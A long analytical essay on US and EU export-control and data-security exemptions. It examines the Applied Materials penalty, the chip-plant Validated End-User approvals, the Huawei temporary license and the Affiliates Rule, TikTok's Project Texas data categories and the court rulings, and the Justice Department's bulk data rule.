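The company did not rely on a license exception. Its compliance group thought the equipment now counted as Korean-made and so fell outside US rules. Those rules leave out many foreign-made products, generally those in which controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of the value. The group decided whether a machine was foreign-made by asking whether the Korean work had "substantially transformed" it, paying particular attention to hours of labor. If a shipment passed the group's checklist, staff manually overrode the software block on sales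 to SMIC.

Substantial transformation is a customs law test that the export rules do not use. BIS concluded that equipment Applied Materials began in Massachusetts and finished at its Korean subsidiary, with parts sent from Massachusetts, was still American. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules, but this was not a defense.

In February 2026 Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the equipment. According to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), that was the legal maximum and the second-largest penalty the agency had ever imposed. The staff and executives responsible no longer worked at the company. Applied Materials must audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits, BIS can bar it from exporting for three years. TrendForce,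 citing Reuters, reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action.

Applied Materials had expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year if SMIC bought its ion implanters elsewhere, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. The penalty equaled roughly two years of that ion implanter revenue but only about a quarter of a year's total revenue from SMIC. The company had also applied in late 2020 for licenses to ship directly from Gloucester. It was still waiting for them while competitors told SMIC that they could deliver at once, so the delay was a bigger burden than the paperwork.

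### Exemptions for transfers within a company

In October 2008 BIS proposed an exemption for in-house transfers called License Exception Intra-Company Transfer. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes a License Exception for Intra-Company Transfers* (2008), it would have allowed an approved parent and the companies it wholly owned or controlled to send one another many controlled items for internal use. It would also have covered showing controlled technology to foreign employees in the United States, which can count as an export. Applied Materials was the first to comment on the proposal, according to BIS's *Record of Public Comments* (2008).

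Under the proposed exemption, BIS would have had to approve the parent company, which would then have had to keep a written control plan, screen the employees who received the technology, and accept audits. Export Law Blog complained that the proposal ran to 23 pages of complicated requirements and included two "poison pills". Companies such as IBM, DuPont and Tokyo Electron commented on the proposal, and BIS never adopted it.

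The Korean shipments would not have qualified, because the equipment was for a customer. The exemption was better suited to cases like a design team split between California and Shanghai. There, screening staff makes more sense than approving an address, because an engineer can leave for a competitor and take the knowledge along. A large company with thousands of such transfers a year might have found the paperwork worthwhile, but a company with one small foreign office would probably have kept applying for licenses.

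The European Union did adopt an in-house exemption, a general authorization called EU007, which covers software and technology but not physical goods. According to the European Union (2021) regulation, general licenses for some electronic transfers, including transfers to a cloud, are meant to reduce the burden on exporters and officials. Ireland's Department of Enterprise states that EU007 is valid for 16 destinations and excludes a list of sensitive items and technology connected with hacking tools, phone interception and internet surveillance. The destinations include Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, but not China.

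To pass the ownership test, the recipient must be wholly owned and controlled by the exporter or by a parent they share, so a joint venture with a local partner does not qualify. The parent must be based in the EU or in one of a few partner countries, such as the United States or Japan, and must guarantee that the recipient will follow the rules.

The recipient may use the technology only to develop commercial products for the group. When that work ends, or if another company buys the recipient, it must return the technology and delete its copies. This addresses the risk that a subsidiary is sold with everything it has received, which the other exemptions mostly leave to later reporting. The rule works better for files than for know-how, since engineers will remember what they learned, and an outsider can hardly prove that no copy remains. The EU avoided the hardest case by leaving China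 off the list.

### Foreign-owned plants after October 2022

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan all had large chip factories in China when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules in October 2022. BIS began requiring licenses for equipment going to any plant in China that made advanced chips, whoever owned it. It would presume denial of applications for Chinese-owned plants but judge those for foreign-owned plants case by case. It also allowed the three companies to keep supplying their own plants, at first for one year.

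Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received a different kind of permission. Shortly before the October rules, the US government told the company it needed a license to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia warned investors that this could delay the H100, because some of its development took place there. Officials then let Nvidia continue that work and, for a limited time, support American customers of the A100 and fill orders through its Hong Kong facility. The temporary permission gave Nvidia time to move its operations without creating a lasting route for the chips. While it lasted, though, BIS depended on the company's own procedures to keep chips in Hong Kong from reaching local buyers.

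Officials replaced the chip factories' one-year permissions with open-ended approvals. Samsung and SK hynix got theirs through the Validated End-User program, and TSMC's plant in Nanjing later received a similar approval. The companies could now plan more than a year ahead. Two companies approved under the program had told GAO in 2008 that this was one of its main benefits.

BIS ended these approvals in 2025. It had come to consider the program a loophole, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025). BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Samsung plant, the SK hynix plant and a third plant in Dalian from the program, effective December 31, 2025. The Dalian plant was still listed under Intel's name, although SK hynix had completed its purchase earlier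 that year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. TSMC also lost its approval. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Revocation of Validated End-User Authorization*, accused the United States of acting out of "selfishness".

BIS had not publicly accused the companies of any violation. Its rules had always allowed it to revise, suspend or revoke the status, so an approval without an expiry date was less secure than it looked. BIS said it would license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. The open-ended approvals had not separated upkeep from improvement so clearly.

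BIS expected about 1,000 more license applications a year. As with Applied Materials' applications, the wait would do more harm than the paperwork, because a chip factory may have to stop a production line if it can't get a replacement part. Annual licenses then replaced the open-ended approvals, so that the companies could get permission for a year's supplies instead of applying for each shipment.

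The annual license lets US officials review a plant's purchases each year and refuse an upgrade without having to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. But a chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so a company that can count on only one year of supplies has good reason to build its next factory outside China.

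## Huawei: the temporary license and the unlisted subsidiaries

The approvals for chip factories in China went to customers that US officials had checked, but in May 2019 BIS wrote an exemption for trade with Huawei, a company it had just listed as a threat. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes phones and telephone network equipment, and carriers and consumers in many countries already depended on both. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) attributed the listing to alleged violations of US sanctions, including providing prohibited financial services to Iran, and to obstruction of the investigation into them.

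The listing of Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States took effect on May 16, 2019. From then on, companies needed a license to send them almost anything subject to US export rules, and BIS would presume denial. Trade continued under a temporary general license, an exemption for routine operations that let companies keep existing Huawei equipment running. It also continued with affiliates that BIS had not named, because the listing did not cover them.

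### What the license allowed

BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) permitted four activities for 90 days from May 20:

- Companies could maintain and support networks and equipment that were already fully operational, including with software updates, under contracts signed by May 16, 2019.
- They could service and update Huawei handsets that had been available to the public by the same date.
- They could tell Huawei about security flaws in its products, as part of research to keep existing networks, equipment and handsets secure.
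- They could work with Huawei on standards for 5G, then the newest generation of mobile networks, in recognized international standards bodies.

For these shipments, the license restored the rules that had applied to Huawei on May 15, the day before the listing. A software patch that could be sent to Shenzhen without a license on May 15 could be sent there again, but an item that already needed a license for China still needed one. Before each shipment, the exporter had to write a certification statement and keep it on file, so BIS would normally see the statement only if it asked for it.

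The cut-off date was the strongest part of the design because equipment Huawei sold under new contracts did not qualify, so the stock of qualifying equipment could only shrink. The phrase "necessary to maintain and support" was weaker, since a single software update often fixes old faults and adds new features.

BIS narrowed the temporary license's wording in August 2019. According to Goodwin (2019), equipment now had to be "directly related to the support and maintenance" of an existing network, and no transaction could "enhance the functional capacities" of the original software or equipment. Exporters also had to obtain a certification statement instead of writing their own. The new wording separated upkeep from improvement, which the open-ended approvals for chip factories had not clearly done.

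### Fifteen months of extensions

The 90-day license was due to end on August 19, 2019. BIS extended it to November 18 and then several more times, finally to August 13, 2020, so it lasted nearly fifteen months. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross explained the first extension by saying that "more time is necessary to prevent any disruption" while consumers moved away from Huawei's products.

Customers of small American phone companies had the most to lose if the license ended. In March 2020 BIS asked the public whether it should keep extending the license. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) summarizes the 25 replies. All 13 from companies and major trade associations supported the license. Some, including the Rural Wireless Association, said as many as a quarter of rural carriers used Huawei equipment. The carriers wanted to replace it gradually, as they would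 any old equipment. It took Congress until February 2020, nine months after the listing, to pass a law authorizing $1 billion to help rural carriers remove and replace equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company.

The other twelve replies came from individuals or anonymous writers. They were highly critical of Huawei and wanted BIS to end the license at once. Some also criticized the Commerce Department for allowing it.

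Many of the companies asked BIS to make the license permanent or extend it by three to eighteen months at a time. Short renewals gave carriers little reason to buy new equipment if they expected another extension, and made it impossible to plan if they doubted one would come. BIS agreed that the short extensions were a burden, but it responded by letting the license expire. It explained that it had always meant the license to give companies time to find other suppliers, and it refused for the same reason to move the May 2019 cut-off date to cover newer equipment.

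BIS permanently authorized one of the four activities, security research. Several commenters had made the familiar argument that security updates should be allowed for safety reasons. The permanent authorization covers work "critical to maintaining the integrity and reliability" of existing networks and equipment, but not general support for networks or phones. Engineers can still warn Huawei about a flaw, but an American supplier needs a license to ship it ordinary replacement parts.

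By the spring of 2020, BIS had dropped the permission for standards work from the temporary license. Companies asked for it back, arguing that American firms could not influence international standards if they had to avoid Huawei in the meetings. In June 2020, BIS issued a separate rule that allows companies to share certain less sensitive technology with listed firms for standards work. Under the rule, an engineer can help draft a 5G standard but cannot hand over advanced designs.

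### How Huawei kept buying

Much of Huawei's supply did not depend on the temporary license. Within weeks of the listing, American chipmakers were selling to the company again. Caixin's *U.S. Companies Find Legal Ways Around Trump's Huawei Blacklist* (2019) reported that Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips, resumed some shipments after its lawyers studied the rules, and that Intel also resumed some sales. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. tech companies sidestep Trump ban to keep selling to Huawei* put the sales at millions of dollars and explained that goods American companies make overseas do not always count as American.

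These sellers relied on the 25 percent threshold for American parts in foreign-made goods. JD Supra noted at the time that the Huawei restrictions covered foreign goods only above this "de minimis" level. The sales were lawful and used no exemption written for Huawei.

The threshold also counts only what is inside the product. A chip made in an Asian factory may contain no American parts even though the factory runs on American machines and software. In May 2020 BIS extended its controls to some such chips, mainly those designed by Huawei or its listed affiliates. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, as several commenters pointed out. In August 2020 BIS dropped the design condition and began requiring a license for chips made with the specified American technology or equipment if they were going into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, or if Huawei was a party to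 the sale.

The August 2020 change took effect immediately, but Huawei could keep using parts it already held because the controls applied to new transactions. The May 2020 rule had included a grace period, and BIS rejected a request to extend it to six months to match the time it takes to produce chips. A grace period spares a factory from scrapping half-finished work, but it also gives the customer time to stockpile.

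Individual licenses account for the largest published sums. Ross said in August 2019 that the government had not yet granted any (Fortune, 2019). But from November 9, 2020, to April 20, 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses for Huawei's suppliers, about 70 percent of the applications it received, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). Those licenses were worth more than $61 billion, an average of about $540 million each. Over the same months, BIS approved 188 licenses for SMIC's suppliers, about 90 percent of the applications, and those licenses were worth more than $41 billion.

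These figures show what officials permitted, and actual shipments may have been much smaller, since a license does not oblige anyone to sell. A policy from August 2020 probably explains part of the high approval rate. Under it, BIS still generally presumed denial but decided case by case on foreign-made items that could support only 4G or older networks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) nevertheless cited the $61 billion as evidence that BIS had to strengthen its controls on Huawei "significantly".

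The temporary license had ended almost three months before this period began. It is hard to know how much trade took place under it, because exporters kept their certifications in their own files. But the license excluded new equipment, and officials granted the largest known permissions for Huawei after reading the applications, so tighter wording in the exemption would not have prevented them.

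### Affiliates that BIS had not named

An Entity List entry covered the named company and any part of it in the same country that was not "legally distinct", such as a branch trading under another name. It did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed that subsidiary too. In BIS's example, a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was also free of the restrictions unless BIS had listed it or the exporter had information that the goods were for the company in China.

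BIS knew about this when it listed Huawei, so it named 68 affiliates on the first day. It added 46 more, half of them outside China, on August 19, 2019, in what the Commerce Department called a routine review. Huawei called the decision "politically motivated". Another 38, in 21 countries and territories, followed on August 17, 2020, bringing the total to 153 companies including the parent.

Of those 38 companies, 22 belonged to Huawei's cloud computing business and 12 were "OpenLab" centers in cities from Suzhou to Johannesburg. Nearly all had "Huawei" in their names, yet they had been off the Entity List for fifteen months, unless they were part of a listed company. The first batch had included Proven Glory and Proven Honour in the British Virgin Islands, and the third included Toga Networks in Israel. An exporter that searched its customer records only for "Huawei" would have missed all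 three.

BIS listed the third batch of affiliates on the grounds that Huawei would otherwise seek to use them to evade the restrictions. In *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020), Ross also accused Huawei and its affiliates of working "through third parties" to obtain American technology. Listing the affiliates did not require proof that each had done so, because the committee that votes on listings can act on a significant risk.

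The delay was longer with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. BIS listed several of its subsidiaries about two years after the parent. In the meantime, a supplier could sell to an unlisted subsidiary without an Entity List license, provided the goods were not going on to the parent and no other control applied. In such a group, the subsidiaries that build the products usually order the parts, so listing only the parent can miss most of the trade.

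BIS was also likely to be slower than the companies it was listing. A listed company can register a new subsidiary without U.S. approval, but to list that subsidiary, BIS has to find it, win a majority vote in a committee of several departments and publish a rule.

### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS replaced the old standard with an ownership test, the Affiliates Rule. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that the old approach could encourage "the creation of new foreign companies to evade Entity List restrictions". The new rule applied the same restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS took the test from OFAC and also applied it to its list of military end users and to some sanctioned parties.

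The notice included a worked example of how the test operates along a chain:

1. Company A is on the Entity List on strict terms. It needs a license for every item subject to US export rules, and BIS presumes denial. A owns 35 percent of Company C.
2. Company B is on the list on milder terms. It needs a license only for items on the Commerce Department's control list, and BIS decides case by case. B owns 15 percent of C.
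3. The two stakes add up to 50 percent, so the rule covers C although no list names it. C takes on A's strict terms. It would do so even if A held the 15 percent and B the 35.
4. C owns half of Company D. D therefore falls under the same terms.

If B sold one percentage point of its stake, both C and D would drop out of the rule. BIS tried to limit this by treating a large minority stake, or shared board members, as a warning sign that calls for further checks. It also kept the power to list such companies by name and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. The test worked only from owner to subsidiary, so listing a subsidiary did not bring its parent or the parent's other subsidiaries under the rule, though BIS advised caution in dealing with the parent.

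The committee could exclude from the rule an affiliate that posed no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner. Companies the rule covered could request this, and BIS expected about 35 requests a year. At an estimated 15 hours each, the requests would take about 525 hours, more than four times its estimate for filling in the extra license applications it expected. Goods already on their way to port when the rule took effect had until October 29 to arrive.

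BIS also issued a new temporary general license, aimed mainly at foreign investment. It allowed shipments to covered affiliates in two groups of mostly allied countries. It also allowed shipments to covered affiliates anywhere else, except the most heavily embargoed countries, if they were joint ventures with an unlisted partner from the United States or one of those allied countries. For example, suppliers could have used it to ship to a chip-packaging plant in China that a listed company owned jointly with an unlisted German firm. All other controls still applied. The license was to last about two months, and BIS gave its end date as November 28 in one part of the notice and December 1 in another.

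### Whether exporters can trace the owners

Officials had practical reasons for the change. BIS had been publishing rule after rule to add affiliates that it could have covered in one step, and members of Congress were watching the problem. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, and three other Republican committee chairmen urged the Commerce Department to investigate several companies. The firm took the letter as a sign that Congress was closely scrutinizing unlisted affiliates.

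Exporters' main objection is that they may have no way to find out who owns a Chinese customer. BIS largely accepted this, acknowledging "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" in some countries and warning that checks would take longer when a listed company was privately held. The government's combined screening list, which exporters had used to look up customers, would no longer contain every company the Entity List covered. Exporters had made a similar complaint about the 2020 rules on foreign-made chips, when one asked how they could "possibly delve that deeply" into their customers' supply chains.

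BIS replied that companies should already be doing these checks to comply with OFAC's rule, and that private firms sell ownership data. This is a fair answer for banks and large exporters, but less so for a small maker of electronic parts whose Chinese customers had no connection to any sanctions program. Such a company would now have to buy the data or learn to trace shareholders itself.

Under the rule, an exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not find out the size of its stake had to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception. An exporter that found no sign of a listed owner could go ahead, but it still broke the rule if one turned out to own half the company. BIS enforced the requirement on a strict liability basis, so not knowing about the owner could only reduce the penalty.

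An Entity List company would find it hard to avoid the rule if it set up a subsidiary in its own name, as Huawei did with its cloud business. It could get around the rule by putting the shares in the name of a friendly individual, because the exporter would see only that person. Strict liability gives exporters a reason to investigate ownership more closely, but they still can't see hidden records. Some would probably stop selling to any customer whose ownership was unclear, including customers with no connection to a listed company.

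### Suspension and the trade talks

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On October 9, 2025, ten days after it took effect, China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. President Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea. Squire Patton Boggs describes the result as an exchange, in which the United States suspended the rule for a year from November 10 and China suspended its October controls. China also agreed to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

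The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, when the rule would have returned automatically. On November 5 BIS filed a notice extending the suspension through January 10, 2027. The two governments held a trade call by video the next day, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026). On November 9 China extended its own suspensions for two months, including those of tariffs, port fees and measures against 11 American companies. *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (Xinhua, 2026) says exporters still have to apply to the Chinese commerce ministry before sending the 16 U.S. organizations goods with both civilian and military uses. Later in the month China also extended its suspension of restrictions on critical minerals, but the restrictions could return in January, according to *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month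 Lifeline* (International Business Times, 2026).

BIS cited evasion as its reason for the rule in 2025, and the trade in minerals does not make evasion less likely. In its notice of the extension, BIS gave no reason for the delay. It also said it had not considered the public comments on the rule and would leave them for later rulemaking, so exporters have had no answer to their objections about tracing ownership. Meanwhile, listed companies will have had fourteen months' warning to sell down to 49 percent or rearrange their holdings.

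BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule without rewriting it, so the rule will take effect again after January 10 unless BIS acts again. The temporary license meant to ease companies into the rule would return with its original expiry date of December 1, 2025. Unless BIS changes that date, joint ventures with American and allied partners will come under the rule with no transition period.

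## TikTok: the data left outside the protected category

Huawei's suppliers had to work out which companies belonged to a listed group. The argument over TikTok was about which data could still pass between the company's American and Chinese sides, not about who owned whom.

TikTok, the short-video app, has about 170 million monthly users in the United States. Its ultimate parent, ByteDance, is registered in the Cayman Islands and has large operations in China, and the US government regards it as a Chinese company. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business. Before the order, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agency heads that examines foreign takeovers for security risks, had reviewed ByteDance's 2017 purchase of another video app, Musical.ly. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case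 so the two sides could look for an alternative.

The alternative was a mitigation agreement, in which a company accepts conditions and CFIUS monitors its compliance, as Lawfare explains. TikTok called its plan Project Texas. According to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the talks involved at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations. TikTok submitted its last draft in August 2022. Its lawyers later complained that CFIUS stopped substantive negotiations after that, the Dayton Daily News reported. The two sides never signed the agreement, but TikTok voluntarily carried out parts of it.

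### Protected, excepted and public data

The plan relied on a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, whose senior managers the government would approve. Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and inspect the app's source code. The draft, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), sorted Americans' data into three classes.

| Class | What it included | What ByteDance could receive |
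|---|---|---|
| Protected data | Passwords, private messages, phone contacts, location, viewing history, typing patterns | Certain fields, for legal matters and emergencies |
| Excepted data | Data that creators chose to share, listed business and engineering metrics, data for running one global service, shopping data, scrambled identifiers for routing users | All of it |
| Public data | Videos, comments and other content open to any user | All of it, in bulk |

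The protected class covered any data collected from an American user, even with the names removed or the figures combined into totals. But it excluded anything in the other two classes, so any part of an American's purchase history that fitted a format on the excepted list was not protected.

That list was stricter than most of the exemptions OFAC and BIS have written. It named the permitted data fields in three annexes instead of allowing whatever was "ordinarily incident" to running the business, and TikTok needed the government's written consent to add fields. The subsidiary had to check each batch for protected data, send the batch only through monitored gateways, and produce evidence from the gateway logs on request.

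The annexes are sealed in the court filing, so outsiders cannot judge how much they allowed, but a glossary just before them gives some idea. It defines terms such as a user's predicted age group and gender, their city, the number of days they have been active and the app or website that led them to TikTok, as well as measures of how well an advertisement worked. Some terms clearly refer to totals, such as the number of people who searched for a given phrase. Others describe a single person, and the public filing does not show whether ByteDance would have received that data for each individual.

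Public data raised a different problem because ByteDance would have received it at a volume and speed that an ordinary user could not match. ByteDance had a plain business reason to receive it, since viewers in France expect to see American videos. A security committee at the subsidiary had to approve in advance any reports ByteDance wanted that went beyond what the public could work out.

### Who could still open protected data

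Some ByteDance employees could also have seen protected data. The draft allowed "certain personnel" to open particular fields for legal and compliance matters or health and safety emergencies. It left most of the terms to a later protocol, which would specify the staff, the fields and the circumstances, and would take effect unless the government objected within 30 days. Staff would have had to work in an environment that Oracle ran and could audit.

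A separate clause banned transfers of protected data to people living or working in China, among other countries, unless the government approved. The ban did not cover excepted or public data.

The draft also excluded the new subsidiary from its definition of a ByteDance affiliate, although ByteDance owned all of it through a chain of companies. Without that exclusion, the rules that barred ByteDance's affiliates from protected data would have barred the subsidiary too. But the exclusion could not make the subsidiary's managers independent of ByteDance.

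### One purchase, from checkout to ByteDance

The shopping category is the easiest to follow because the draft gives its conditions in the main text. For example, an American might buy a phone case through TikTok.

1. The purchase and the payment details start out as protected data, stored with Oracle.
2. TikTok tells the buyer that it may share data about the sale with ByteDance and its affiliates outside the United States. The draft required a notice, and the buyer did not have to agree.
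3. The American subsidiary selects the fields that match the sealed shopping annex. The glossary suggests what these might include, such as whether the customer put the item in a cart, paid for it or returned it.
4. The selected data, now excepted, goes through a gateway to ByteDance, which may use it for commercial purposes related to the sale. The seller and others involved in the transaction may receive what they need.
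5. One year after the sale, only the American subsidiary may keep the data, unless a shopping function listed in the annex still requires it.

The draft did require the data to be "necessary", but only for "commercial purposes related to the sale". Those purposes include delivering a phone case to the buyer, but arguably also studying which customers return phone cases so as to sell more of them, which could justify sending far more data. The seller and the courier could probably complete the sale without ByteDance seeing any of the data.

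The one-year limit has the same weakness as the EU's deletion rule for subsidiaries, because ByteDance could delete a year of sales records and keep whatever it had learned from them.

### Why the government rejected the categories

TikTok and the government both accepted that some American data would go to China under the draft agreement. The government's most basic objection was that the draft allowed this at all. Chinese law requires ByteDance to help with the state's intelligence work and to give the state access to private data the company holds, according to a House committee report that the Supreme Court later cited. A Chinese agency could therefore have demanded the excepted data once ByteDance had received it, without anyone breaking the agreement.

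TikTok answered that it had stripped identities from much of the data. The government replied that someone could get around this protection, but did not say publicly how. It is well known that a record without a name may still identify one person if it combines a small town, an age group and an unusual set of habits.

The government also doubted that it had the staff and visibility to catch violations of the agreement, and it did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. The draft let the government make TikTok suspend the platform, a power TikTok called a "kill switch", but only for specific failures, such as running source code that Oracle had not reviewed. Officials wanted to be able to use that power based on their own assessment of the danger.

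TikTok's strongest argument for the excepted category was that cutting off data sharing with the global service would leave it unable to compete with rival platforms that had no such restriction. This was probably true, but it also showed how much the American app depended on ByteDance. TikTok's witnesses described the two as "highly integrated", and the government used their statements against it.

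The recommendation algorithm, which picks the videos each user sees, was the hardest part to separate. Under the draft, records of what Americans watched and skipped were protected data, and the American copy of the algorithm ran on Oracle's servers, but ByteDance would still have developed the code, partly in China. The government told the Supreme Court that ByteDance trained the algorithm on the data it collected, and that the company had earlier declined to stop sending American data to China for this purpose. Training on data improves a product even if nobody reads any user's record, so a rule that only restricts who may open files does not address this use.

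### Reports of leaks

Much of the evidence that data escaped comes from journalists and former employees. A House committee collected the press reports before Congress acted. According to them:

- staff in China had repeatedly opened nonpublic data about American users;
- ByteDance employees had used the app's data to track the physical locations of particular Americans;
- TikTok had stored Americans' Social Security and tax numbers on servers in China.

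Former employees also said staff shared American data on internal messaging systems that colleagues in China could read. They said the subsidiary running the American platform had several times approved sending data to China. A government witness cited *Forbes* articles that described ByteDance staff misusing American data after TikTok had set up its data-security unit.

Ordinary viewers have no reason to give TikTok a tax number, so those records most likely came from creators who earn money on the platform. The draft protected payment details but excepted data that creators chose to share with TikTok to advance their commercial position. A creator who submits a tax form to get paid has chosen to share it, and for a commercial reason. The better reading is that the exception doesn't cover tax forms, because they do nothing for a creator's position on the app. But the wording is open to argument,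 and a company that wanted to keep its payment system in one place would have had a reason to argue otherwise.

In TikTok's public answer, a spokesperson said that "all new protected U.S. user data" was in Oracle's cloud in the United States, behind monitored gateways (Tubefilter, *A leaked draft of TikTok’s U.S. government agreement shows unprecedented federal oversight*, 2023). Even if accurate, the statement did not cover excepted data, public data or anything TikTok had collected earlier. The draft agreement would have required ByteDance to hand over its old protected data and destroy its own copies, with outside auditors checking, but nobody signed it, so the government never gained the right to require this.

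TikTok's own timeline also shows that the separation took time. The company formally set up its data-security department in May 2022 and began routing all new protected data to Oracle in June, but it kept copying that data to its global servers in Virginia and Singapore until October. Some of the misuse that journalists reported may date from those months, which would make it weaker evidence against the finished system, but the D.C. Circuit's summary of the reports does not give dates.

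Most of the reported conduct involved data that the draft would have protected, so it is weak evidence about the excepted category and better evidence of how well ByteDance kept to its own internal limits. The D.C. Circuit noted that its decision did not depend on the press reports. None of the public evidence shows that the Chinese government obtained data on American users through TikTok.

### The courts

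Congress passed a law in April 2024, without waiting longer for an agreement, that would bar American companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless ByteDance divested it. For a sale to qualify, the president had to find that it ended Chinese control and ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance or its affiliates, including cooperation on the algorithm or an agreement to share data. The law had no category like excepted data.

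TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment because the draft agreement would have protected the data while restricting speech less. The *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024) gave TikTok some independent support, arguing that the agreement offered unprecedented safeguards and reduced the risks.

The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's challenge on December 6, 2024. The judges assumed that the law had to pass the strictest constitutional test, under which a less restrictive but equally effective alternative would have defeated it. They had "no doubt" that the agreement would reduce the government's concerns to some extent. But they noted that, by TikTok's own account, ByteDance would still receive excepted data and have some access to protected data.

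TikTok tried to present the disagreement as one about facts, such as whether removing names from data works or whether Oracle could review all the source code. The court treated these as questions of judgment. Both sides knew what the draft provided for but disagreed on whether it was enough. The judges would not overrule the executive branch on that, and wrote that the result would be the same even if TikTok won every factual point.

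The Supreme Court upheld the law six weeks later in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It applied a less demanding test that did not require Congress to choose the least restrictive option, so the agreement mattered less. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand user data from it because China had better ways to gather intelligence. The justices replied that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction, "even if China has not yet leveraged" its relationship with ByteDance. They relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed.

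Neither court decided whether Project Texas would have worked. Under their rulings, Congress may refuse a company's offer of partial separation when officials cannot verify it, even if the offer would do some good. A company therefore takes a risk by relying on a carefully written exemption, because how well it is written may not matter if the government distrusts the company.

### Ireland's decision

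In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok's handling of personal data for the EU, fined the company over access to data rather than ownership. Staff in China could open European users' data remotely, and the regulator treated that access as a transfer of data to China. It found that TikTok had not shown that the data would have protection there equivalent to what EU law guarantees.

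TikTok had told the regulator during the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, but it later reported finding some on servers there. TikTok appealed the decision.

The late discovery supports the American officials' worry about monitoring. TikTok was under investigation and had strong reason to answer correctly, yet it gave the regulator wrong information. An outside monitor with less access than the company's own engineers might well have missed the same servers. The Irish case also rules out an argument that the American draft left open, because the regulator treats reading a file on a screen in Beijing the same as moving it there.

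### The 2026 joint venture

The American law was due to take effect on January 19, 2025, two days after the Supreme Court ruled. TikTok kept operating while the two governments negotiated. They reached a framework on September 15, 2025. Ten days later, in an order, President Trump declared the planned arrangement a qualified divestiture and delayed enforcement for 120 days so that the parties could close the deal. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, the order would also end the 2020 restrictions once CFIUS had approved agreements with the investors. Keller, Chuck and Cummings (2025) wrote in *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations* that the deal's success would depend on who owned and controlled the algorithm, the source code and the user data.

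The joint venture closed in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping a minority stake. The new company took over content moderation, the security of American users' data and the American version of the algorithm, which it is to retrain on American data. ByteDance's side kept advertising, e-commerce and "interoperability", meaning the job of making the American app work as part of one global service.

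Those three functions closely match the excepted data in the 2022 draft, which had annexes for business metrics, interoperability and shopping. The draft is probably still the most detailed public guide to the data these functions need. An advertising business has to know roughly whom it is reaching and whether they bought anything. An online shop needs records of orders, payments and returns. A global service needs public videos and a way to tell which users belong on the American system. The draft allowed scrambled versions of usernames, phone numbers and email addresses for that purpose.

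The public does not know whether the joint venture's contracts use the same categories, set the same one-year limit on shopping data, or send the data through monitored gateways. The division of functions alone does not determine whether ByteDance's side runs the advertising business from the United States and keeps the data there or passes the data to engineers in China.

The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 law, which rules out data-sharing agreements with ByteDance's side, because a company can hardly sell advertising on an app without receiving some data about its users. The shared data may be too limited to count, or the advertising business may be separate enough from ByteDance's Chinese operations to comply. The law leaves that decision to the president, who made the finding in the 2025 order, before the joint venture existed.

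## The US bulk data rule: corporate-group, compliance and clinical exemptions

The draft TikTok agreement would have covered one company's data, but the Justice Department's rule on sensitive personal data, which took effect in April 2025, applies to all American companies. The rule, which the department calls the Data Security Program, bans some transfers to countries of concern and sets security requirements for others. It has eleven exemptions, and a transfer that fits one of them is usually exempt from both the bans and the security requirements.

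### Which data and which countries

The six countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule restricts dealings with "covered persons". A foreign company is covered if it is registered or headquartered in one of the six countries, or if their governments or other covered persons own at least half of it. Foreign individuals are covered if they live in one of these countries, or work for one of their governments or for a covered company. An American firm's subsidiary in Shanghai is therefore a covered person, even if it is wholly American-owned.

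One commenter objected that a company 49 percent owned by a country of concern is as risky as one at 50 percent. The Department of Justice replied in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) that companies needed a clear threshold and already knew the 50 percent threshold from other programs. The department can still add companies below 50 percent to its list by name.

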